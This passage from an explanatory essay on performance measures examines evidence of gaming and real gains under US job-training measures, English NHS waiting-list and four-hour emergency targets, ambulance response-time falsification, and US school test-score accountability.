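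Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used this trial to test the official measures. They split the trainees into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and work history, and found that the subgroups that scored best on the measures were mostly not those that gained most from training. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains, and in many of the relationships higher scores went with smaller gains. Among women, each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage at the end of the programme went with a $578 smaller gain in earnings over 18 months, though the margin of error just includes zero.

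The measures counted people who had jobs, whether or not training had got them the job. Training raised the earnings of women on welfare by an estimated $3,624 over 30 months and appeared to have no effect on the earnings of other women. But women on welfare still tended to earn less afterwards, so a centre that wanted good figures had a reason to turn them away. Most of the other subgroup differences were too uncertain to interpret, and Heckman and colleagues found no clear overall loss from choosing the applicants who were easiest to place.

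This kind of check shows whether a measure is a good guide to value, but not whether the reward made staff work harder, as Heckman and colleagues acknowledge. It is also slow, because many things besides the programme affect what people earn years later, and only a comparison group can separate their effects from the programme's. The trial took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million, so this kind of check comes too late to help an official who has to set next year's budgets.

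Measuring outcomes a few months later is a cheaper compromise, but it fails if the later outcome is rewarded too. From 1990 the department judged centres on whether trainees had work three months after leaving. In Courty and Marschke's survey of managers, nine of the eleven who answered questions about this said their staff had begun tracking trainees through those three months. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the three months were up. The managers said they did not contact the trainees again after that.

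### Testing whether the link weakens

The change in 1990 also allowed Courty and Marschke to try a more general test. *A general test for distortions in performance measures* (2008) proposes measuring how closely an indicator tracks true value across many organisations, before and after it starts to carry a reward. Before the reward, a high employment rate mostly reflects good training or good luck. Afterwards, it also reflects how cleverly managers exploit the rules. If the indicator then tracks true value less closely, the reward has probably distorted the indicator.

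Suppose that centres' employment rates at first depend only on the quality of their training, so that the correlation between the rates and true value is 1. Once the rates are rewarded, they also depend on skill at timing reports, which is unrelated to quality and varies just as much. The correlation falls to about 0.71. Effort substitution can also weaken the correlation, so to identify gaming in particular, Courty and Marschke look at the covariance, which is the correlation without adjusting for how widely each quantity varies. In their model, a fall in the covariance is evidence of gaming as long as the incentives as a whole have not become weaker.

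The test can miss gaming that is widespread but uniform. If every centre adds 11 points to its employment rate, the correlation does not change. The test can also wrongly suggest gaming when a scheme has worked. If a reward brings all the weak centres up to the standard of the good ones, little real variation is left, so luck accounts for more of the remaining differences and the correlation can fall.

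Courty and Marschke applied the test to the three-month measures and found results consistent with the reward having distorted those measures, but Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, describe this support as weak. They also identify a problem when organisations choose their own measures. A firm may adopt an indicator that has, by luck, recently tracked the firm's value unusually well. The link will then weaken even if nobody games the measure.

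Sloof and van Praag looked for gaming in American companies that had begun to pay their top executives according to "economic value added", which is profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the firm uses. They matched these companies with similar ones that did not use the measure, and tracked how closely it followed shareholders' returns in both groups. The link weakened in the companies that paid executives on the measure, relative to the others, and they concluded that executives were gaming it. They add that the measure may still be better than the alternatives, since probably no measure a firm could realistically use is free of distortion.

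## Did England's waiting-list targets get patients treated sooner?

In the early 1990s some NHS patients waited more than two years for planned treatment such as a hip replacement. They waited first to see a specialist and then, if they needed an operation, for admission to hospital. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait for admission in England, which it lowered in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months at the end of 2005.

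The government enforced the maximum wait through published star ratings, with the same threat to managers' jobs as in the ambulance trusts. Bevan and Hood called this regime "targets and terror". The government calculated each hospital's stars from about 50 kinds of targets, with the emphasis on a few "key targets", including waiting times. Highly rated hospitals got more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses.

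Scotland had controlled its own health policy since 1999 and chose a gentler approach. It kept its existing guarantee of a maximum 12-month wait, published no waiting times for individual hospitals and did not tie managers' jobs to them. Researchers could therefore use Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the regime.

### The comparison with Scotland

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, followed both countries from 1997–98 to 2003–04. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

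Effect of the regime = change in England − change in Scotland

The method works only if waits in the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they did before 1999. The share of patients on the list who had waited over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data source. Even the smaller estimate is a relative cut of about 20%. The equivalent cuts were about 35% for waits over nine months and 60% for waits over a year.

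The estimates vary partly because Scotland's published list left out patients with an exception code, which hospitals gave to people who had put off an admission or whose condition was a low priority. In December 2002, the published list included only 79,000 of the nearly 109,000 people waiting. Almost nobody on the published list waited more than a year, whereas an average of about 12% of patients on the full list did over the period. The published figures left out most of Scotland's long waits even though the stakes were far lower there than in England.

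The English figures had a milder version of the same problem. Hospitals could suspend patients who were unfit for surgery or unavailable, and the official count left out the time they spent suspended. Propper and colleagues also reconstructed the list from discharge records. These records include the whole wait and nobody used them to judge hospitals, so they can serve as an audit indicator. The yearly averages in the table are calculated from the study's regression results, and the last column divides the fall in the discharge records by the fall in the official count.

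| Share of English list waiting over | Official count, 1997–98 | Official count, 2003–04 | Discharge records, 1997–98 | Discharge records, 2003–04 | Real share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28.3% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 18.4% | about two-thirds |
| 9 months | 13.6% | 3.4% | 14.3% | 7.3% | about two-thirds |
| 12 months | 4.8% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | about three-quarters |

Most of the reported fall in long waits was real, but some patients were still waiting over a year when the official count of such waits reached zero. The share of the fall that was real could be higher than the table suggests, because some of the extra suspended time may have been justified, for example by a patient's illness. It could also be lower, because discharge records leave out patients whom hospitals removed from the list and never admitted.

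A follow-up by the same team, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), covered all waits, including short ones. It estimated that the regime cut the average wait by 13 days, from about three months. It cut the wait that one patient in ten exceeds by 55 days, from about nine months. The shortest waits became about a day longer.

Judging by the study's coefficients, only about a third of the 13 days came from shorter waits in England, and the rest came from longer waits in Scotland. The estimate is still valid if English waits would also have lengthened without the regime, and published figures for Wales and Northern Ireland, which didn't have it either, suggest that they would have. But a typical English patient in 2003 would have noticed little change since 1998, and the clear gains went to people who would otherwise have waited longest.

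England was also hiring more NHS staff in these years. Allowing for staff numbers halved the 2007 study's estimate of the effect on waits over nine months, from 4.1 points to 2.0. In the follow-up, allowing for staff, spending and the population's health made the estimated effects slightly larger. Extra staff may therefore explain part of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

The follow-up also compared English hospitals with each other, which avoids the problem of national differences. It measured the pressure on each hospital as the percentage of its waiting patients whose waits would exceed the limit unless they were treated within three months. For each extra percentage point, the hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. A national rise in funding would not easily explain why the hospitals closest to missing the target increased admissions the most.

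Neither study can separate the targets from the threat to managers' jobs or from the publication of results, because England introduced them all together.

### Did other patients pay for it?

A hospital could have shortened its waiting list by neglecting emergencies, sending patients home early or treating long-waiting patients ahead of sicker ones. Propper and colleagues checked for all three. Relative to Scotland, England's planned admissions rose by 11%, while its emergency admissions and average length of stay did not change detectably. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell slightly in England, but the decline had begun before the targets were introduced, and hospitals under more pressure did no worse than others.

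Death rates within 30 days of admission also showed no harm. Relative to Scotland, the rate fell by 0.33 percentage points for all patients and by 2.1 points for heart attack patients, whose average was about 16%. The heart attack result is a reason for caution about the whole comparison, because a target for planned operations has no obvious way of saving people who arrive with a heart attack. Something else had probably improved in England at the same time. When the researchers compared English hospitals with each other, they found no link between target pressure and deaths.

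Propper and colleagues did find that pressure changed how hospitals managed their lists. Compared with a hospital under light pressure, one under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter, but it also removed about 180 more from the list without admitting them and suspended about 70 more. Some of those removed will have died, recovered or had the operation elsewhere, and a hospital under pressure has good reason to check. The researchers concluded that the extra removals and suspensions were either better management or too few to affect patients' health overall. However, their health measures covered only patients who reached hospital, so the study could not have detected harm to someone who was wrongly removed and never got an operation.

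Some hospitals cheated. In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that nine NHS trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some staff had followed incorrect procedures, and others appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately. Three of the trusts had been doing it for about three years or more, so the practice began before the star ratings. We can't tell from nine known cases how common it was elsewhere, or how much of the later fall in waits was false.

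Bevan and Hood argue more generally that the regime could work only if most managers were honest and stayed honest under pressure. They divide managers into "saints", who report their own failures; "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor hide them; "reactive gamers", who share the government's aims but cheat when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject those aims and conceal what they do. They worry that honest managers will see gamers getting better ratings and start to copy them. This prediction is a good reason to audit the figures, but it does not show how much gaming took place. The discharge records suggest that gaming and generous use of the suspension rules did not account for most of the fall in long waits, at least up to 2004.

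The strongest evidence of harm comes from a later study of 161 English trusts by Shimaa Elkomy and Graham Cookson. Trusts with shorter waits had more patients readmitted within 28 days, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, a summary from OHE, the health economics organisation that Cookson was about to lead. Elkomy and Cookson suggest that some trusts freed beds by discharging people too early. But patients at trusts with shorter waits also reported larger improvements in their health, which the summary attributes to trusts that had become more efficient.

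The two research teams can both be right, since they measured different things. Patients sent home too soon may be readmitted but survive, so readmissions can rise while death rates stay the same. But Propper and colleagues found no fall in average length of stay relative to Scotland, which is evidence that early discharge was not a widespread response in the first years.

The designs also differ in strength. Trusts with short waits may differ from those with long waits in their patients, staff or local care services, any of which can affect readmissions. The comparison with Scotland removes differences that stay constant over time, and the comparison among English hospitals tests whether those under more pressure responded more. Propper and colleagues' evidence should therefore count for more on whether the regime shortened long waits. Neither design establishes whether the regime harmed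 anybody. The readmissions suggest possible harm to patients who were treated, and neither team followed the people whom hospitals took off their lists.

### The dispute over removals in 2025–26

The NHS now measures the whole wait from referral to the start of treatment. Its standard is that 92% of people on the list should have waited no more than 18 weeks. It last met that standard in 2016. The government set an interim target of 65% for March 2026, and the NHS reached 65.3%, up from 58.8% in July 2024, according to The King's Fund, a health think tank. But 8% of the waits on the list were still longer than 38 weeks (NHS England, 2026).

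Some of the improvement came from checking the list for duplicate entries and people who no longer needed treatment, which the NHS calls validation. Ministers' answers to MPs' questions, compiled by the Conservative health spokesman Stuart Andrew (2026), show that NHS England spent £32.5 million on validation in 2025–26 and that hospitals received £33 for each "clock stop" above an agreed baseline. A clock stop is an event that ends a wait, such as treatment, a decision not to treat, or the patient's death. The payment gave hospitals a financial reason to close more cases than usual.

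The target gave hospitals another reason to remove entries from their waiting lists. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases on its list and 640 have waited less than 18 weeks, so it scores 64%. If staff remove 20 of the longest waits, whether those are duplicates or patients who still need treatment, the score rises to 640 ÷ 980 = 65.3%, and the hospital meets the target without treating anyone.

National performance rose by 2.7 percentage points in March. Twenty-one trusts made their entire improvement for the year in that month, according to an analysis by the trade magazine HSJ that the charity Patient Safety Learning reproduced. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’* quoted experts who attributed most of the March improvement to a record number of unreported removals from the list. The list grew again in April, according to Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress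 stalls after NHS ‘sprint’* (2026). The timing suggests that hospitals were working to the deadline, much like the American job-training centres that chose when to close their files. But the hospitals had also received extra money to treat more patients before the deadline, and a rush to clean up the list may have removed entries that should have been removed months earlier.

"Unreported removals" sounds more sinister than it is. NHS England does not count them directly but works them out from other figures:

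Unreported removals = list at start + new cases − reported completions − list at end

Suppose a hospital starts the month with 1,000 cases on its waiting list, adds 200, reports 170 completions and ends with 990. That leaves 40 unreported removals. Of these cases, 20 might be patients whose treatment was recorded too late for the monthly return, eight might be duplicates, eight might be patients who missed a first appointment, and four might be patients who still needed an operation. Only the last four should have stayed on the list, and removing them would be gaming only if staff did it to improve the figures rather than by mistake.

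Removing a duplicate corrects the count, because the patient is still listed once and waits just as long as before. The shorter list is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence of faster treatment. A fair comparison would also remove duplicates from the earlier figures.

Removals greatly affect the size of the list. In *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, Watson and Fisher (2025) found that hospitals reported only 86 completions for every 100 new referrals in May 2025. The list would have grown on those figures, but it fell because of about 245,000 unreported removals a month. Such removals also happened when the list was growing, so they need to be compared with their usual level. Sky News estimated that the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000 if removals had stayed at their level under the previous government. By this estimate, the extra removals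 account for two-thirds of the fall, though some may have been patients whose treatment went unreported.

NHS England replies that these removals are not new. Its *Derived unreported removals* puts them at 17% of all removals before the pandemic and 14% since 2021. Among unreported removals with a recorded reason, 49% were patients who had started treatment, almost the same as the 50% among reported completions. NHS England also found that at least 73% of unreported removals involved some hospital care before or after the removal, compared with at least 87% of reported completions.

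This is good evidence against treating all unreported removals as cheating, but weaker evidence that the recent increase was harmless. An average since 2021 can hide a spike in one month, and the reasons come from only 113,000 records in 2025, out of roughly three million unreported removals a year. Hospitals that record a reason may also be more careful than those that don't. A patient can also have an appointment and leave the list but still need the operation.

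Both sides have blurred the reasons patients leave the waiting list. According to Andrew's record, a minister told MPs in June 2026 that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care and roughly 15% from validation. But reported completions include patients who declined treatment or died, and NHS England's figures show that only about half of the completions with a recorded reason were for patients who had started treatment. Six days after the minister's statement, a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *NHS* page stated that validation and unreported removals are different.

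Critics are also wrong to treat every unreported removal as one that the NHS paid for. At £33 each, £32.5 million would pay for about 986,000 clock stops, but there were 3.18 million unreported removals in 2025–26. Even 986,000 is too high an estimate of the unreported removals that the NHS paid for, because hospitals closed some of the paid cases in time and reported them as completions. The health department has said that it does not hold a central count of the cases removed through validation, so nobody can calculate the actual number.

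To separate corrections from gaming, the NHS would need to record why each case left the list and whether the removal earned a payment. It would also need to record whether the patient was treated, knew about the removal or later rejoined the list. Independent staff could phone a random sample of removed patients and ask whether they still needed care. If hospitals were removing people wrongly to meet the target, the share who still needed care should be higher in March than in other months, and higher at trusts close to the 65% line.

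Little of this information is public. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) concluded in March that the waiting-time figures met official standards, but asked NHS England to explain unreported removals better. Andrew complained to the regulator in June. The regulator's reply (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026) agreed that the figures do not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or show who later returns to the list. On its *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* page, NHS England promised a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals during the summer and autumn of 2026, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

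## Did the four-hour emergency target help patients?

The star ratings that shortened waiting lists also covered hospital emergency departments. The government wanted nearly every emergency patient to go home, move to a ward or transfer to another hospital within four hours of arriving. It announced the target in 2000, first applied it to 90% of patients and raised that to 98% by 2005. As with waiting lists, managers' jobs were at risk, and hospitals that reached the target early in 2004–05 received money for investment.

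Reported waits fell quickly. The National Audit Office, quoted by Bevan and Hood, found that 23% of patients stayed longer than four hours in 2002, compared with 5.3% between April and June 2004, even though more people were using the departments. The review *Emergency department crowding* reports that in 15 hospitals Mason studied over four years, the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3%.

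Patient surveys also show progress, but from a lower level. In 2002–03, 69% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department. By 2004–05 it was 77%, while the official figure was 96%. The size of the official gain depends on the starting point. Measured from 2002, when 77% of patients left within four hours, it is 19 points, and the 8-point gain in the surveys is 42% of that. But most trusts officially reached 90% in 2002–03, and measured from there the official gain is about 6 points, less than the gain in the surveys. Patients may also misremember how long they waited, so the surveys are better evidence that waits fell than of how far they fell.

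### The suspected tricks

Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, found that hospitals commonly brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations while the government was measuring performance. Inspectors found hospitals keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for anyone they admitted, and some met it by moving trolleys into hallways and classifying them as beds.

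These tactics differed in how much they helped patients. Extra staff shorten waits, but only temporarily. Cancelling operations is effort substitution. Holding patients in ambulances is gaming, because they wait just as long, and it can leave nobody free to answer the next emergency call.

Departures also clustered just before the limit. Of the patients who left in the last ten minutes before four hours, 66% went to a ward, compared with 21% of all patients, according to 2009 figures cited by The King's Fund. Doctors may have been admitting people to meet the target, but patients with complicated problems tend to stay longest and to need a bed, so some of the difference would exist without a target.

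Researchers can check each of these suspicions against hospital records. If staff send people home too early, more of them should come back. If doctors admit patients just to meet the target, admissions should rise. If hospitals neglect other work, its quality should fall. Kelman and Friedman tested for gaming and effort substitution with data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. Waits fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the suspected harms.

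Two related studies reached similar conclusions. A study of 15 English emergency departments, reported in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, found that admissions, deaths in the department and return visits within a week did not change between 2003 and 2006. Return visits that ended in admission rose at first and then fell back. In *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman (2007) studied temporary government incentives for hospitals. Performance was better before, during and after the incentive periods, as one would expect if managers had made lasting changes. If hospitals had improved only for show, performance should have dropped as soon as each incentive ended.

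Finding no evidence of harm does not show that there was none. Every trust had the target, so a harm that affected all of them equally would be hard to distinguish from a national trend. Hospital records also omit some of the harms critics feared, such as a patient waiting an extra half-hour in a parked ambulance. Hospital-wide figures can hide a change that affects only patients close to the four-hour limit.

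### What the cluster at four hours reveals

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, focused on those patients. They could not compare hospitals with and without the target, because all of them had it, and nobody had systematically collected waiting times before it began. So they used the cluster to estimate what would have happened without the target. According to a 2019 version of the paper, they did this with records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013.

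They counted departures in ten-minute bands. They set aside the bands between three hours and six hours forty minutes, fitted a smooth curve to the rest and extended it across the gap. They chose the end of the gap so that the surplus of departures above the curve before four hours equalled the shortfall below it afterwards. The curve estimates when patients would have left if the four-hour mark had carried no reward or penalty.

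Compared with this curve, patients in the gap left 21 minutes (8%) sooner on average. Those who left within the limit only because of the target left 59 minutes sooner. Across all patients, most of whom the target did not affect, the average reduction was 7 minutes.

It is harder to work out how the target changed patients' care. Admissions jump just before four hours, but part of the jump comes from patients who would have stayed longer without the target and were more likely to need a bed anyway. Suppose 80% of the patients who leave in the fourth hour would have left then without the target, and doctors would have admitted 35% of them. The other 20% would have stayed past four hours, and doctors would have admitted half of them.

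Expected admission rate = (80% × 35%) + (20% × 50%) = 38%

If doctors actually admit 43%, the target has changed the decision for 5 patients in every 100. Gruber and colleagues made this calculation with real data for several outcomes. They call the difference a "distortion effect", whether it is good or bad for the patient.

| Outcome for patients leaving in the fourth hour | Estimated effect of the target | Relative change |
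|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12% |
| Tests in the emergency department | +0.1 per patient | +5% |
| Cost of ward care over 30 days | +$126 per patient | +5% |
| Death within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |

The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, and Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were made only to meet the target. Much more surprisingly, they estimate that 17,800 more patients in 2012–13 were alive 30 days after their visit because of the target. The benefit faded somewhat, but deaths within a year were still 3% lower.

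They then examined whether the admissions or the shorter waits had saved these lives. For the most dangerous diagnoses, waits and deaths fell by more than average under the target, but admissions did not rise by more than average. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the admissions. Death rates fell most among patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other blood-vessel problems, for whom fast treatment is known to help. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay rarely affects, did not change significantly.

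### How far to trust the mortality estimate

The curve is reliable only if the target did not affect patients outside the gap. If doctors neglected people with quick problems to treat those approaching four hours, the method would miss the added delay and overstate the benefit. Gruber and colleagues therefore checked whether new arrivals waited longer when many other patients were close to the limit. Those likely to need more than three hours waited noticeably longer, but those likely to leave sooner showed no comparable delay. Starting the gap at any point from 160 to 200 minutes made little difference to the results.

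The mortality estimate also assumes that the patients whom staff hurried out before four hours were no healthier than those who stayed longer. If staff moved the healthier patients first, deaths among the early leavers would look low even if nobody lived longer. Gruber and colleagues tested this assumption by running the same calculation on characteristics that a target cannot change, where it should show no effect. It showed none on age or arrival by ambulance, but the share of women among the early leavers was half a percentage point too high, and their score for earlier illness was 4% too high. The illness result suggests that staff gave priority to sicker patients, in which case the true fall in deaths would be larger than the estimate.

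The test is not very powerful, because age, sex, ambulance arrival and earlier illness together explain only about 6% of the variation in who dies, and a doctor at the bedside can see much that these records leave out. But doctors had little opportunity to choose between patients, because typically only three or four in a department were nearing the limit at once, about as many as there were doctors on duty. If staff had been leaving the sickest patients behind, cancer deaths among the early leavers should also have fallen.

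Staff could also have entered false departure times. In genuine records, the final digit of the waiting time should be spread evenly from 0 to 9, while people who invent times tend to favour some digits. By this check, staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. A careful forger could pass this check, but there is other evidence against widespread forgery. In any week of 2011–12 when a hospital missed the target, it paid $300 for each patient who stayed too long, about twice what it earned from an average emergency patient. Even so, 23% of hospitals missed the target that year by less than two percentage points, a gap that a few false entries could have closed.

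Even if the estimate is right, it covers only part of the policy's effect. It compares the target with a world in which hospitals had the same staff, computers and funding but no four-hour target, so it leaves out anything hospitals gained or lost by reorganising. It also leaves out any harm to patients waiting in an ambulance outside, or at home because the ambulance was stuck there, since the data start when a patient enters the department.

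### Bad decisions and better health

Kelman and Friedman found no distortion and Gruber and colleagues found a lot, but the two results are compatible. If the target cut waits by 21 minutes for patients in the gap and by 7 minutes for everyone on average, about a third of patients were in the gap. Raising their admission rate by 4.6 percentage points would raise the rate for all patients by at most 1.5 points, from about 24%. A change that small is easy to miss in figures for whole hospitals. The studies also cover different years.

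By the same arithmetic, the fall in deaths is little more than 0.1 points across all patients. That may help explain why a systematic review, cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department*, concluded that the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. Gruber and colleagues' method is better suited to detecting an effect this small, but their result depends more on the method's assumptions.

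If Gruber and colleagues are right, the four-hour target saved lives even though such a crude deadline led doctors to make some worse decisions. Emergency doctors often cannot tell at first which headache is a stroke. Hurrying everyone means admitting some patients who don't need a bed, but it also gets patients with unrecognized emergencies to a specialist sooner. They estimate the cost at $43,000 for each year of life gained, cautiously assuming that the benefit lasts only one year. This is slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 that they give as the British benchmark for good value, and less than half the usual American one. Investigators looking for unnecessary admissions hospital by hospital would have found many, and their findings could easily have led a minister to scrap the target.

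### Why ambulance times were different

Ambulance trusts faced the same star ratings and a similar deadline, but there inspectors found that staff had altered the times. In accurate records, the number of responses falls unevenly as the minutes pass, with no sudden drop at eight minutes. Where there was a drop, Bevan and Hamblin report, inspectors used the number of calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine. In most trusts with a significant drop, the actual number fell outside the prediction's margin of error. One trust had a spike at every full minute, but only because its staff had rounded the times they entered by hand.

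Exposure did not always stop ambulance staff from inventing response times. Staff in Wiltshire were still doing so in 2006, although the inspectors' earlier report had listed the service among the worst offenders and its leadership had since changed at least twice. The government's 2006 audit, which followed a tip-off from whistle-blowers at one trust, found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately.

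The difference probably depends on what staff can still do as time runs out. A doctor whose patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes can still meet the target by making a decision, even a poor one. Once an ambulance has taken eight minutes and ten seconds to arrive, staff can only make it appear to have met its target by changing the record. Ambulance trusts also disagreed about when the clock should start, and their staff could correct times by hand. By 2011, emergency departments had computer systems that tracked each patient's wait and warned staff as the limit approached.

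A target that covers more of a patient's care is harder to game at the points where measurement starts and stops. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the later redesign of the ambulance standards called for 90% of stroke patients to have a brain scan or clot-dissolving treatment within 180 minutes of the emergency call. Holding a patient in an ambulance outside the hospital would make this target harder to meet, because the wait would count towards the 180 minutes.

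### The long decline

The government lowered the four-hour target from 98% to 95% in 2010, and the next year it became one of several indicators of quality. By 2019, the NHS had not met even the lower target nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*. Annual attendances had grown from 21.5 million to 22.9 million between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the population was ageing. NHS England published plans in 2019 to overhaul the target, and a review's proposals included measuring the average wait. NHS performance has not returned to its earlier level. The Institute for Government judges in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) that overall performance has stabilised, but that the government is unlikely to meet any of its goals for the service because its demands compete with one another.

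The fine for each late patient dropped from $300 to $170 in 2015, so the decline in performance doesn't cleanly show what happens when hospitals no longer have the capacity to meet a target. But Gruber and colleagues' comparison of quiet and crowded days shows how capacity limits the response to a target. When the wards were full, the pressure to admit patients before four hours produced fewer admissions, because there were fewer beds to send them to. A deadline can make doctors decide sooner without freeing any beds, and fining a hospital that is short of beds leaves it with less money to open more. Reported performance got worse for years while hospitals were still paying fines, which is hard to explain if they could easily have falsified the figures.

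## Did test-based school accountability raise learning, or only scores?

Researchers who study American schools have better data than those who studied the four-hour target. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme, regularly tests samples of pupils across the country. Its results have no consequences for schools or pupils, so they can serve as an audit indicator for the tests that states use to judge their schools.

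In the 1990s some states began rating schools by their pupils' test scores. Texas went further than most. From 1994 it tested reading and maths in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10, and used the results to rate each school publicly. Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and scores affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". The governor, George W. Bush, became president in 2001 and in 2002 signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which took a similar approach nationwide. States had to test every pupil in grades 3 to 8 each year and report what share of each school's pupils were proficient in reading and maths. Schools that kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe intervention.

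### State tests and low-stakes tests

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the Texas test with gains on NAEP. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, made a similar comparison in Chicago, which had introduced its own school accountability policy in 1996–97. Both studies measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile.

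| Gain in standard deviations | High-stakes test | Low-stakes test |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Texas, grade 4 maths | much larger than on NAEP | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Chicago, maths, by 2000 | about 0.3 | none found for younger pupils |
| Chicago, reading, by 2000 | about 0.2 | none found for younger pupils |

The Texas ranges cover different racial groups, and the Chicago figures are gains above the city's earlier trend. White fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, so by this measure 42% of their gain was real. The share was about 31% for the group with the largest gain on the state test.

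Even the real part of the reading gain may have had little to do with the Texas ratings, because reading scores were rising across the country. Only white pupils in Texas improved more than their counterparts elsewhere, and the difference was just 0.08. In fourth-grade maths, however, Texas pupils improved substantially more on NAEP than pupils nationally, although the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996, which includes two years before the state test was fully in place. In eighth-grade maths, Texas was only slightly ahead of the national trend.

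The gap between black and white pupils also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. It widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, to about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might be spending the most time on practice for the state test. Another possible reason is that the state test was too easy for the best pupils, who could not score any higher while others caught up. But this ceiling would also have held down the state's reported gains, so without it those gains would have differed even more from the gains on NAEP.

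Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND released their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. Another RAND team had recently praised Texas because its pupils did well on NAEP compared with similar pupils in other states. The two reports conflict less than Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* suggested when it described them as being in direct conflict. Texas pupils could do better on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere even if the gains on the state's own test were several times too large.

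Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on a second maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. School averages usually agree more closely than individual scores, because averaging removes much of the luck. The correlation between the second maths test and a science test, for example, rose from 0.55 for pupils to 0.78 for schools. But the correlation between the two maths tests fell from 0.46 to 0.02. A parent who compared these schools by their state maths scores would have learned almost nothing about how they did on the other test. The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to generalise from them.

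### An old test, four years later

A low-stakes test may understate real progress if pupils don't try. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked for this in a large, poor urban school district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district published each school's scores and had replaced one commercial test with another in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

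The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the level of an average pupil seven months into third grade, about when the district held its tests. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. With the new test in 1987, the median fell to 3.7, and by 1990 it had climbed back to 4.3. But on the old test, the median school in 1990 scored only 3.7, after an adjustment to make the two scales comparable. A typical school that appeared to be six months ahead of the national average was therefore only at the average. Its score was also about the same as the 1987 median on the new test, before teachers had got used to it, so most of the rise since then probably came from familiarity with the test.

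To see whether lack of effort explained the difference, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel version of the district's current test, with nothing at stake. Their scores were within a month of schooling of the official ones. Practice may have offset some loss of effort, since the pupils had taken the official version a few weeks earlier, but a large loss is unlikely. The evidence of inflation was weaker in reading, where the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990.

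### What Chicago's pupils learned

Chicago put pressure on pupils as well as schools. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths or go to summer school, and those who failed again usually had to repeat the year. In autumn 1997 the city held back about 20% of its third-graders. It also placed schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs.

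Scores rose sharply after 1996, while scores in other large Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat, so the policy very probably caused the increase. Pupils' scores were also rising on a state exam that now mattered much less, but in grades 3 and 6 that rise had begun before the policy and did not speed up afterwards.

In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob does not conclude that the gains were worthless. He points out that the state exam put more weight on problem-solving and the city's test more on calculation, so scores on the two might have diverged even without coaching. He therefore compared gains by type of question. The share of correct answers rose by about 7 percentage points on calculation and number concepts but by only 4.3 points on problem-solving. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, though guessing could explain only a small part of the gains.

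This pattern looks like a narrow, partly real improvement. A child who has learned to add fractions has learned something, even if they still struggle with word problems. Jacob objects to testing experts who dismiss such gains for not carrying over to the whole subject. His point is fair, but most parents and politicians read a maths score as a measure of maths as a whole, and by that standard the scores were inflated.

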